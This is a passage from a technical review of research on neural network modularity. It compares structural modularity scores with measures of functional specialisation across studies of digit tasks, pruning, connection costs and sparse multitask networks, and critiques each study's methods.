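$$S_{ij} = \frac1K\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|,$$

where *K* is the number of inputs, *y<sub>o</sub>* is an output and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of a unit. Lange et al. used each measure with and without correcting for its overall size in each unit, which made eight versions. They then searched for the grouping of each hidden layer with the highest Q, treating similarities as connection strengths.

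They applied this to 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The upstream and downstream groups differed greatly even within one layer of one network, though the researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly similar groups. The disagreement was slightly larger in 500 untrained networks, so training did not cause it. The downstream measures agreed with each other about as much in the untrained networks as in the trained ones, while the upstream measures agreed with each other only after training.

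A high Q can also come from redundant units rather than from groups that do different jobs. When dropout raised Q in these networks, the number of groups hardly changed, and Lange et al. concluded that dropout had made the units within each group behave like near-copies of each other.

Upstream grouping is the natural choice for environmental factors because it groups units by the parts of the world they respond to, but the groups still depend on the measure. If two factors usually occur together, covariance may put their units in one group even when each unit responds to only one factor. Input sensitivity can separate those units if the factors affect different parts of the input. The two measures can disagree for the same reason that statistical independence and other criteria divide an environment differently.

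Subtasks are harder to assign. Downstream grouping works when subtasks serve different outputs, as in the example with sums and odd digits, but it can fail when they contribute to the same output in the same way. In a network that adds two digits, recognising each digit is a separate subtask, but raising either digit by one raises the total by one. Output sensitivity therefore can't distinguish the units that read one digit from the units that read the other. Upstream grouping would separate them. A subtask has both inputs and a use for its answer, so a test for it should consider both, for instance by clustering units by their inputs and then ablating each cluster to see what it affects.

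The same distinction applies to subspaces. In recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues chose subspaces that could produce the right answers, and confirmed by ablation that the network needed them. In a vision model, they chose the content and style subspaces only by which images produced similar activity, which is an upstream criterion. Lange et al. give a reason not to assume that the later parts of the model use content and style separately just because it represents them in separate subspaces.

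## Does modular wiring make the modules specialise?

Béna and Goodman built a network with modular wiring, trained it on a task that divides easily, and checked whether its modules split the task between them. The modules shared the work unless there were almost no connections between them.

### Two digits and one bit

In the main experiment, each network had two densely connected modules of 25 recurrent units, with a fraction *p* of the possible links between them. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. If both digits were even or both were odd, the network had to name one of them; otherwise, it had to name the other. It had two to five time steps to answer.

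A module can recognise its own digit without information from the other module. To determine which digit the network should name, it needs only one more bit, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. Each module had its own output units, and the module with the highest output gave the network's answer. Béna and Goodman chose this rule so that the modules would have to coordinate through the links between them rather than at the output.

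*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes an earlier version with 100 units per module. When a link's weight fell to zero, the training algorithm removed it and activated another at random, so a network did not have to keep the links it started with.

### Three measures and one score

The 2025 study measures in three ways how strongly a module is associated with a digit:

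- **Probing:** a separate network learns to name the digit from one module's activity, and the measure is its accuracy.
- **Ablation:** a new output layer learns to name the digit from both modules together. The researchers then switch one module off and record how much accuracy falls.
- **Correlation:** the researchers keep one digit the same while the other varies, and check how similar the module's activity remains.

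Despite its name, the ablation measure resembles a probe, because it tests the new output layer rather than the network's own answers. When Béna and Goodman retrained the whole output layer in the earlier version, they found that probes can succeed even on random weights, so they passed each module's activity through a bottleneck of five units before reading it. When the modules have separate inputs, a module's accuracy on the other module's digit is more informative, because information about that digit can only have arrived through the links between the modules.

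To get a single score, let *M*(*m*, *k*) be the result for module *m* on digit *k*, and let *b* be the result expected by chance. Then

$$\bar M(m,k)=\frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b},\qquad F^m=\bar M(m,0)-\bar M(m,1),\qquad F=\frac{|F^0-F^1|}{2}.$$

The first step rescales each result so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. *F<sup>m</sup>* is 1 for a module that holds only digit 0 and −1 for one that holds only digit 1. *F* is 1 if the two modules specialise completely in different digits.

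Suppose a probe reads the first digit from module 0 with 95% accuracy and the second with 55%, and from module 1 it reads the first with 50% and the second with 95%. Chance is 10%.

| | Digit 0, rescaled | Digit 1, rescaled | *F<sup>m</sup>* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Module 1 | 0.44 | 0.94 | −0.50 |

The score is (0.44 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.47.

A perfect division of labour would score a little below 1. If a module's only information about the other digit is whether it is odd or even, a probe can narrow that digit down to five possibilities and guess correctly 20% of the time, which rescales to 0.11. A network that recognised both digits perfectly and whose modules exchanged exactly one bit would therefore score 0.89. A score of 1 would mean that the modules had exchanged nothing useful about their digits.

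### Weak specialisation in strongly modular networks

All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation stayed weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. In the earlier version, with larger modules, the probing and correlation scores began to rise only when Q was above 0.49. A third measure, based on weight masks, rose gradually from the start, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4.

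The number of links explains why. At a Q of 0.49, about six links still run in each direction. Six on-or-off links would have 64 possible states, more than enough to distinguish ten digits in a single time step. The links in these networks carry graded values over several time steps, so they can transmit even more. Each module can therefore pass the exact identity of its input digit to the other, even when the wiring looks almost completely separate.

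Counting routes instead of links gives a similar result. In one step, activity can pass between only 6 of the 625 pairs of units with one unit in each module. In three steps, it can go from any unit in the first module to a unit with an outgoing link, cross over, and then reach any unit in the second module. At least six three-step routes therefore connect each of the 625 pairs.

Q also doesn't depend on module size. At *p* = 0.01, two modules of 25 units have six links between them in each direction and two modules of 100 units have 100, but both networks have the same Q. A researcher who wants to know whether modules can keep their computations separate should also report the number of links and time steps.

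More links also made the networks more accurate. According to the supplement to a later preprint of the study, networks with the fewest links were right only about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. The most specialised networks were therefore among the worst at the task. One bit of communication is enough in principle, but training often failed to find a solution that worked with so little. Some of the near-maximum specialisation may come from modules that had not learned to work together rather than from an efficient division of labour.

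### Looking at routes through the network

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, propose measuring routes directly. They put all the weights of a recurrent network, including those of its inputs and outputs, in one matrix *W*. Each entry of *W<sup>k</sup>* multiplies the weights along every *k*-step route from one unit to another and adds up the results. To combine routes of different lengths, they compute

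$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1}\left(\frac{\alpha W}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where *L* is the number of time steps, λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest eigenvalue of *W*, and α = 0.8 makes longer routes count for less. The part of *R* that links inputs to outputs is a map of how strongly each input can influence each output.

In one task, 16 noisy inputs formed four groups, and the network had to output the underlying average of each group after five time steps. The best solution combines each input only with others in its group. The network's input–output map had a correlation of 0.99 with this ideal pattern, while the weights between hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24. Tasks that required subtracting, adding or multiplying the groups' averages gave similar results, with correlations of at least 0.92 for the map and at most 0.19 for the hidden weights.

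The contrast is less striking than it looks. Inputs and outputs have fixed labels, but hidden units can be numbered in any order, so even a hidden matrix with four perfect clusters could correlate poorly with the ideal pattern. Clustering the hidden units first would be a fairer test. A high correlation for the map is also partly expected, because a network that performs the task well must connect the right inputs to the right outputs. The map can show whether information crosses between groups, but not which hidden units perform the computation.

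Sharma and colleagues suggest that modular wiring leads to modular function only if the routes through the network stay within the modules. This fits the experiment with two digits, where the direct links mostly stay within a module but the longer routes don't.

### Correlated digits and spare capacity

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were the same. Specialisation disappeared when they usually matched, because recognising one digit then reveals much about the other. Specialisation was stronger when each module had to recognise letters from its own separate set, so that learning to read one set was less useful for reading the other.

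Part of the effect of correlation could come from the measure. If the digits match 80% of the time, a probe on a module that has seen only its own digit can name the other digit with 80% accuracy on pairs with the same correlation. The score would then be 0.22 even if no information had passed between the modules. Testing the probe on uncorrelated pairs would separate this effect from a real change in the network.

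Module size affected specialisation most when both modules received both images, much like the imaginary retina network in which each group of hidden units received all eight pixels. A module with enough units can recognise both digits by itself, so it does not have to specialise. Specialisation appeared when the modules were too small to do this, though it was weaker than in networks with separate inputs. When each module received only its own image, the number of links between modules affected specialisation more than module size did.

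Limited capacity also seems to encourage modular wiring. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several cognitive tasks instead of one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Learning the tasks one after another produced the most modular networks.

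### A module that makes all the decisions

Specialisation was also higher when both modules fed a shared output layer than when they had separate outputs and competed to give the answer. Adding a bottleneck before the output increased it too, perhaps because the output layer could then do less of the computation.

With separate outputs, one module often ended up making all the decisions. To do so, it had to represent both digits, while the other module only supplied information. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is also a kind of specialisation, though their measures don't count it as one.

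The score can hide this arrangement. Suppose a probe reads both digits from module 0 with 95% accuracy, but from module 1 it reads that module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit only at chance. Then *F*<sup>0</sup> is 0 and *F*<sup>1</sup> is −0.94, so the score is 0.47, the same as in the earlier example, where both modules had partial information about the other's digit. Here the decision is computed in module 0 and module 1 only supplies its digit, whereas in the earlier example the two modules do similar work. Reporting both values of *F<sup>m</sup>* is better because they distinguish these cases.

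### Specialisation that changes over time

A module's specialisation can also change over time. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output layer. When the images stayed the same, specialisation in networks with many links dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. All the information about the digits was available from the start, so further communication added little.

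With noise that changed at each step, specialisation in these networks kept falling. Each new view of a digit contained fresh evidence, so it remained useful for the modules to exchange information.

In a third experiment, each image began as pure noise and its digit appeared at a random time. Each module started to specialise in its own digit when that digit appeared. If the other module's digit hadn't appeared yet, the other module also began to specialise in the visible digit. Once both digits were visible, each module first favoured its own, and then specialisation declined. These changes happened faster in networks with more links. A researcher who probed such a network only at the last step could conclude that its modules weren't specialised, even though each had specialised in its own digit a few steps earlier.

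One way to study timing from the weights is to compare routes of different lengths. An input that arrives at the final step takes two steps to reach the output, while one that arrives two steps earlier takes four. Sharma and colleagues trained networks that received useful signals and pure noise at alternating steps. The four groups of inputs appeared clearly in the routes that carried signals, but only faintly in those that carried noise. Both kinds of route used the same hidden weights, so a single map of the weights would not show this difference.

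### Separate functions without separate wiring

The experiments with two digits fixed the wiring and measured the function that developed. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) did roughly the reverse in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*. They divided a recurrent network's units into two equal groups, left the connections between them unrestricted, and trained the groups to share as little information as possible.

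A second neural network estimated the mutual information between the two groups' activity. The main network then learned to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_I\,\hat I,$$

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is its error, *L*<sub>reg</sub> is a penalty on squared weights, *Î* is the estimated mutual information, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. The estimator trained 20 times for each step of the main network, so that its estimate would keep up.

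In the first task, the network had to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses could switch each bit on or off. All 20 networks succeeded, with or without the penalty on mutual information. Q for the correlations between units' activity averaged 0.30 with the penalty and was about zero without it. Q for the weights averaged 0.11 with the penalty.

Functional modularity rose within the first 300 training steps, while structural modularity rose more slowly. The order was the same in a second task, in which the network had to separate two chaotic signals from their sum.

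Training can change a unit's activity in these networks only by changing weights, so the function did not change before the weights did. Small changes to many weights probably made the groups' activity less related before the weights formed visible clusters. The penalty acts directly on activity and only indirectly on wiring, so it isn't surprising that the change showed up in activity first. This result doesn't show whether function would precede structure without such a penalty.

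The timing results for the memory task also come from a selected half of the networks. In the other ten, Q for the weights stayed below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues examined one of these and found that one group performed the task almost alone, while the other was nearly disconnected and mostly produced noise. Mutual information between two groups is also low when one produces only noise, so a low value doesn't guarantee that both have a function. The timing results for the signals task are more representative because they include all 20 networks.

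That task also provides the clearest evidence that groups can have separate functions without separate wiring. Removing the penalty on squared weights reduced Q for the weights from 0.088 to 0.013, but left Q for the correlations almost unchanged, at 0.38. The groups' association with the two signals also remained about as strong as before. Looking only at the weights would have revealed almost no modules, even though the groups still did largely different jobs.

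In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) also found that penalising long connections can align a network's structure with its function. They placed 400 hidden units on a square grid, trained the network on 20 cognitive tasks with this penalty, and let units swap places when swapping shortened the connections. Units that were active in similar tasks ended up close together. In networks without the penalty, such units were no closer than in randomly shuffled copies.

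However, the missing spatial clusters are weak evidence of a mismatch. Without a penalty on distance, a unit's position on the grid has no effect on the network, so there is no reason to expect similar units to be neighbours. They may still have been strongly connected to each other. The experiment shows that penalising distance can make units with similar functions cluster together on the grid, but it does not show that the other networks lacked modular wiring.

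### Sparse networks with several tasks

A penalty on weights can also change how specialised the weights are, even in a network that isn't divided into groups. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to apply five rules to the same pair of binary numbers, *a* and *b*. The rules were *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), and each had its own output units.

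After training, the researchers deleted one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept roughly the quarter of the weights in every layer that affected its output most, or fewer if many weights had no effect, and deleted the rest. The remaining sub-network usually performed that rule well and the other rules worse.

They also scored how strongly the selected weights' influence was concentrated on single rules. For the weights leading into the third hidden layer, the median score without a penalty was 0.28 at the end of training. With a strong penalty on absolute weights, it was 0.88, up from 0.52 after the first fifth of training. Weights leading into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised. A penalty on squared weights produced larger sub-networks and less specialisation in the deeper layers than a penalty on absolute weights, which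 tends to reduce unneeded weights to zero.

The separate outputs explain part of these results. A weight that leads to another rule's output can't affect the rule in question, so the selection always deletes it, and the other rules must fail to some extent whatever happens in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues faced the same problem in their double-addition experiment. The measurements of individual hidden weights are better evidence, but the outputs can influence these too. If a penalty leaves a unit in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight leading into that unit matters only for that rule. Shi and colleagues suggest that earlier layers compute features several rules need and later layers make the rules easier to separate, which could also be part of the explanation.

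Giving one rule five times as much weight in training did not reliably make its sub-network more separate. Emphasising *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*) improved performance on all five rules on average, while emphasising *a*² or *b*² improved performance on the chosen rule but harmed it on the others. The sub-networks were more specialised when *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*) was emphasised.

In a final test, Shi and colleagues fed the output of the sub-network for *a* + *b*, together with the original *a*, into the sub-network for *ab*. The combination computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without further training, and at the two strongest penalties in this test it was at least as accurate as the original network. The parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers supplied the connections between them. Csordás and colleagues thought their own networks failed to reuse an adder because they had to learn such connections.

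The study provides evidence that a general preference for sparse weights can lead to specialised function. It doesn't measure whether the weights for each rule also form clusters, so it doesn't show whether the wiring is modular.

### Groups that compete for images

If clustering the weights doesn't make groups specialise, making them compete might. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a hidden layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stayed on. They turned the groups' activity for image *x<sub>i</sub>* into a set of probabilities, *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), and added the following term to the usual error:

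$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q).$$

Here *B* is the number of images in a batch, *H* is entropy, and *q̄* is the average of the probabilities over the batch. The first part rewards a clear choice of group for each image. The second rewards using all the groups about equally, since otherwise one group could be chosen for every image. Neither part uses the images' labels.

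The researchers compared these networks with ordinary ones and with networks trained by Golechha and colleagues' method to have weak connections between groups. They measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group, which can be at most 1.39 nats (2 bits) for four groups. They also assigned each class to the group it activated most often, then ablated that group. The table shows results for photographs from 100 classes. The ablation results are for the first grouped layer in networks that have two.

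| Training | Accuracy | Information about class | Accuracy lost on the group's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32 points | 22 points |
| Weak connections between groups | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37 points | 16 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22 points | 11 points |

Weakening the connections between groups hardly increased the information about classes, while competition increased it about 18-fold compared with ordinary training. Some increase in information about images is expected, because the competition term directly trains the network to activate different groups for different images. The term doesn't specify that the division should follow classes, yet classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

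The ablation results are less favourable to competition. The difference between the effect of ablating a group on its own classes and on the others was 11 points with competition, about the same as in ordinary networks, and 22 points with weak connections between groups. In the next layer, the difference was largest with competition, at 18 points, against 14 with weak connections and 7 with ordinary training. Whether clustered wiring produces almost no specialisation therefore depends on the measure. The networks with weak connections divided the classes very unevenly, with a few groups dominating most of them, while competition more clearly produced a balanced division that followed the classes.

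Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same added term but left all the groups on. The most active group still revealed a lot about the class, but the networks performed poorly when the researchers kept only that group. Each group was associated with particular classes but still relied on the others. In networks trained with only the winning group active, that group could do its layer's work alone.

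### Distinct causes of mismatch

Each cause of mismatch below calls for a different check.

| Cause | Result that illustrates it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too much communication between modules | Specialisation stayed weak above Q = 0.4 in the digit task | The number of links and time steps |
| Spare capacity | Modules that saw both digits specialised only when they were small | Whether smaller modules divide the work |
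| Correlated factors | Digits that usually matched prevented specialisation | Probe results on uncorrelated inputs |
| Unequal roles | One module often made all the decisions | Each module's score separately |
| Changing function | Specialisation fell after the modules communicated | Every time step |
| Wiring costs too weak to shape the connections | Without a weight penalty, Q was 0.38 for activity and 0.013 for weights | Clusters in activity as well as weights |
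| An idle group | One group in a memory network did almost nothing | Whether each group contributes to the task |
| Shared early processing | Early layers stayed less specialised than later ones in the five-rule networks | Each layer separately |
| Clustering unrelated to the task | Weak connections between groups added little information about image classes | Ordinary networks with arbitrary groups |

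## Do networks recover the modules of a task whose structure is known?

Researchers who design a task know at least one good way to divide it, so they can measure how closely a network's modules match that division. Some also design the network's internal structure, which lets them check whether a method for finding modules finds the ones they put there.

### Scoring a match

Suppose a network has eight units, four of which should serve the left half of a task and four the right half. A clustering program divides them into two groups of four. One group has three left units and one right unit, and the other has one left unit and three right units.

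A simple way to score the match is to pair each cluster with a different task module so that as many units as possible match, then take the percentage that do. Here six of the eight units match, or 75%. But with two equal groups, this score can't fall below 50%, and a random even split averages 63%.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance by counting pairs of units. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the clustering puts together, *B* the number that the task puts together, *S* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

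$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B) - AB/N}.$$

The term *AB*/*N* is the value of *S* expected by chance, so the index is 1 for an exact match and averages 0 for random groups of the same sizes. In the example, *A* and *B* are both 12 and *N* is 28, so 5.14 shared pairs are expected by chance. The two divisions share 6 pairs, and the index is only 0.125. The index is exactly 0 for trivial divisions, where all eight units fall into one module or each unit forms its own.

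A permutation test shuffles the units among the clusters many times, keeping the cluster sizes the same, and counts how often the shuffled clusters match the task at least as well as the real ones. In the example, 34 of the 70 ways to choose four units for the first cluster match at least that well, so a 75% match is no evidence of correspondence. With 80 units in the same proportions, the match would again be 75%, but only about 1 shuffle in 67,000 would do as well. The adjusted Rand index would be only 0.24, so the match would be weak but almost certainly not due to luck. It makes sense to report both the adjusted Rand index and the result of the permutation test.

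The index can be low because clusters mix units from different task modules, as in the example, or because they divide a task module into smaller pieces. If the network had two clusters of two left units each and two clusters of two right units each, no cluster would mix the sides, but the index would be 0.36 and the one-to-one match would be 50%. Networks that learn one operation twice, as Csordás and colleagues' did, could score lower for this reason.

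### Evolving networks with a connection cost

Clune and colleagues evolved networks for the retina task under two kinds of selection. In one, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other, networks with shorter connections also had an advantage. The measure was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden units placed to make this sum as small as possible. Accuracy still mattered more, because the sum counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

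They ran each version 50 times and examined the best network from each run. To see how quickly networks adapted, they took networks with perfect accuracy and switched the goal between "an object on both sides" and "an object on at least one side". The figures for accuracy, Q and number of generations are medians.

| Result | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
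| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with units that solve each subproblem | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "at least one" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "at least one" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The third and fourth rows report direct tests of correspondence. For the third, Clune and colleagues split each network into two modules, using the split with the highest Q, and checked which inputs fell in each module. There are 127 ways to divide eight inputs into two groups, so a random division would almost never separate the left inputs from the right ones.

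However, that baseline is too generous. The inputs stood in a row and long connections were penalized, which could push neighbouring pixels into the same module whatever the task. A row of eight can be cut in only seven places, and the middle cut separates left from right. A rate of 56% is far above one in seven, but the middle cut might also be common because it is the most even.

Clune and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the inputs in a random order in each run. Q was 0.35, not significantly different from before. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length also produced modular networks, so modular wiring didn't depend on having the pixels of each half side by side. To measure correspondence, it would be more useful to know how often the modules in the shuffled runs still separated the original halves.

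The fourth row counts runs in which one unit always output the correct answer for the left half and another always output the correct answer for the right half. This happened in 39% of runs, and the inputs separated in 56%, so in at least 17% of runs the inputs separated without such a pair of units. Some of those networks may have spread an answer over several units, which this test would miss.

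The cost made networks more modular partly for reasons unrelated to the task. Among low-cost networks that solved the retina task perfectly, those with the lowest costs were the most modular. But randomly generated networks with low costs also tended to be modular, even though nobody had selected them for any task. The cost also raised Q in the four-pixel task, which has no best even split for the modules to match.

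The match was closer on tasks with clearer parts. Clune and colleagues evolved some networks to compute five separate XOR functions and others to compute XOR functions nested inside one another. Separate modules for the parts appeared in nearly every run with the connection cost and almost never without it.

Removing connections at random did not have the same effect as selecting against them. Networks evolved without a connection cost became neither sparse nor modular, even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

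### Solving subproblems without modular wiring

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) used a similar method on a task with several levels. The network receives eight bits. It can find the answer by computing the AND of each of the four neighbouring pairs, then the XOR of the first two results and of the last two, and finally the AND of those. It can also reach the same answer without computing any of these intermediate values.

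To find out which subproblems a network solved, the researchers checked every hidden unit, and every group of hidden units in the same layer, against each gate. A unit or group passed if some threshold on its total output separated all the inputs for which the gate's answer was true from all those for which it was false, out of 256 inputs. This test can detect an answer spread over several units, but it also has many chances to find a match by luck, since layers of four, four and two hidden units contain 33 groups, counting single units. The same search found far fewer solved subproblems in networks evolved without a connection cost, so the number of groups can't explain the difference.

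They also measured hierarchy. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of steps from unit *i* to unit *j*, the influence of unit *i* in a network of *N* units is

$$C(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ \text{reachable from}\ i}\frac{1}{d(i,j)}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i \big(C_{\max} - C(i)\big).$$

The hierarchy score, *H*, is high when a few units can reach much of the network and most can reach little. It does not depend on the strength of connections.

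Networks evolved with a connection cost were more modular and more hierarchical than those evolved without one, and they solved more subproblems. Across all the networks, the share of subproblems solved correlated with modularity at 0.87 and with hierarchy at 0.96. These correlations combine two very different sets of networks, so they may largely reflect the effect of the connection cost.

In a further experiment, Mengistu and colleagues tried to separate the two properties by selecting networks for accuracy, low connection cost and low modularity at once. The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for accuracy alone, but they solved significantly more subproblems. Judged by modularity scores alone, the two sets of networks would have seemed equally far from the task's structure.

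The extra subproblems could come from hierarchy or just from having fewer connections. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections and found that sparse ones tended to be hierarchical. A unit with only two incoming connections can compute little except a simple function of two values, and the task consists entirely of such functions. Mengistu and colleagues leave open whether sparsity accounts for some or all of the faster adaptation they observed in these networks.

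### Pruning networks trained by gradient descent

Patil and colleagues first tested whether gradient descent alone would make a network's wiring match the structure of its task. One task had four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs.

To measure how strongly the weights linked input *i* to output *j*, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path and added up the products:

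$$\pi(i,j) = \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j}\ \prod_{w \text{ on the path}} |w|.$$

If the network's wiring followed the task, this sum should be much smaller for inputs and outputs that belong to different parts. It was significantly smaller in networks with one hidden layer, but in those with two or three, the tests did not show the expected separation at any of the three widths.

The deeper networks answered every case correctly, so this doesn't mean that they confused the two parts. The measure ignores the signs of weights, so it counts influences that cancel. In the imaginary retina network with units *L* + *R* and *L* − *R*, the next layer recovers *R* as half their difference. The two paths from *L* to this result have weight products of ½ and −½, so *L* has no effect on it. Without the signs, the products add up to 1, the same as for the paths from *R*. The statistical tests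 also compared only four path sums with four others, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

Another task had an intermediate function that many outputs used. It should have needed only three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, and the researchers confirmed that a network of that size could learn it. But in larger trained networks, nearly every hidden unit carried a share of the paths to the outputs.

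Patil and colleagues then developed a method that removes hidden units first and connections second.

1. Train the network, then estimate how much the error would change if each hidden unit's activity were zero.
2. Remove a percentage of the units with the smallest effects and train the network again.
3. Repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Go back to the last version that could, and continue with half the percentage, until not even one more unit can go.
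4. Do the same with connections, removing those with the smallest weights.

When the researchers removed only connections, the networks separated the independent inputs and usually recovered the two reused units in the second hidden layer. They didn't recover the three densely connected units before them, perhaps because early pruning had removed some connections from every unit. Removing units before connections solved this problem.

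To find modules in the pruned network, they first listed which later units each unit could reach. They then grouped units in the same layer with similar lists, and merged strongly connected groups in neighbouring layers.

The clearest success came from a network that classified two handwritten digits, with separate outputs for each. Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials with different widths, depths and random starts, and 33 ended with two completely separate modules. But this task is the easiest possible case, because neither digit affects the other's outputs and the network can lose every connection between the two sides without losing accuracy.

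The results were more mixed for a task with several stages. The network saw two digits from 0 to 7, and its three outputs were logical functions of the digits written as three-bit numbers. A natural solution has two modules that read the digits and three that compute the outputs. The pruned networks usually had the three output modules. Shallow networks failed to separate the two modules that read the digits, but deeper networks separated them with high accuracy. Even in deep networks, the units in the middle layers usually formed a single module instead of belonging to a particular digit or output.

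Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have been deep enough. Another possibility is that the networks never computed the six bits separately, since training rewarded only correct outputs.

In the logic tasks, the method found a sub-function more reliably when more outputs used its result, and less reliably when two sub-functions shared many inputs. This makes sense because pruning keeps whatever saves connections, and computing a value once saves more connections when eight outputs need it than when only one does.

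For some functions, many of the trials counted as failures produced a different valid function graph, which computed the right function but needed two to six more connections than the intended one. A success rate measured against a single graph therefore underestimates how often networks find a valid division. Other pruned networks matched no function graph that the researchers could identify.

### Does pruning reveal modules or create them?

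Each round of retraining changes a pruned network's remaining weights, so the final network isn't just the original with its unimportant parts removed. The modules could have existed from the start, hidden among connections that cancelled each other, or they could have formed because pruning left the network with fewer connections.

The evidence suggests that pruning creates modules in a network's wiring rather than exposing ones that were already there. The deeper networks that Patil and colleagues tested had no detectable separation between modules before pruning and clear separation after it. Pruning also works much like Clune and colleagues' connection cost, since it keeps the network with the fewest connections that still performs the task.

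For function, Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that sparsity pressure changes the network itself. When they trained their five-rule networks without a penalty on absolute weights, the extracted sub-networks only partly preserved the rules. With a mild penalty, the sub-networks kept about the same share of the weights but performed the rules much better. With a stronger penalty, they were much smaller, and their accuracy was still close to the full network's. If the penalty had only removed irrelevant weights, sub-networks of the same size should have worked about equally well with and without the mild penalty.

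Even if pruning creates the modules, the task affects which ones remain afterward. Patil and colleagues also tested a function with no separable or reused parts, and pruned networks could end up with a single module. Their main purpose is to discover how a task divides, and for that it hardly matters whether the modules existed before pruning.

It does matter to someone who wants to explain the original network. One test would be to note which units end up in the left-digit module after pruning, then replace those units' activity in the unpruned network with their activity for another pair of digits. If the module already existed, the network should give the new left digit and the old right digit. If both answers changed, or neither did, the pruned network would be a poor guide to the original.

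### Noise and learned wiring

Researchers can also encourage a network to follow its task during training. As an earlier section described, noise that grows with a unit's activity produced four clusters in networks that had to learn four independent functions, while noise of constant size did not. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* explains why. If the noise in unit *i* has a variance of σ²|*h<sub>i</sub>*|<sup>α</sup>, where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's activity, it adds

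$$\Delta E = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2\,|h_i|^{\alpha}$$

to the expected squared error in the next layer. With constant noise, α is 0 and this is just a penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden activity to mix the four functions leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so mixing costs nothing extra. When α is 1 or 2, the penalty also depends on how active each unit is, and mixing can increase it.

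The researchers then changed the task to see whether the clusters would change too. They replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form. In one version, the network had to mix the second and third inputs before applying the four functions, and the first hidden layer had three clusters while the later ones had four. In the other version, the mixing came after the functions. The earlier layers had four clusters, and connections between the two channels appeared only in the last layer. This is stronger evidence of correspondence than a single count of four clusters, because the wiring changed to match the position of the mixing step.

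However, the number of examples needed for the clusters to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network has to see examples that lie close together and differ in that input.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether groups of units correspond to intermediate values in functions with more complicated graphs, using their network that learns a position for each unit. They grouped the trained units by position. To decide which intermediate value a group represented, they trained a linear probe on it and compared the result with those for 200 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Only groups that beat 95% of the random groups could be matched one-to-one with intermediate values.

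They then checked whether the connections between groups matched the arrows in the hidden graph. In the table, precision is the share of the network's connections that are in the graph, and recall is the share of the graph's arrows that appear in the network. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect match. The last column leaves out arrows that start at the inputs.

| Hidden graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without inputs |
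|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with four levels | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Graph with reused values | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Tree with another type of function | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Randomly generated graphs | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

On average, the F1 scores were more than three times those of untrained and randomised networks. But the match was far from complete, and part of it came from connecting the correct inputs, which is easier than organising the later steps. The scores also depended on how the researchers grouped the units, so they chose the grouping method before the final evaluation.

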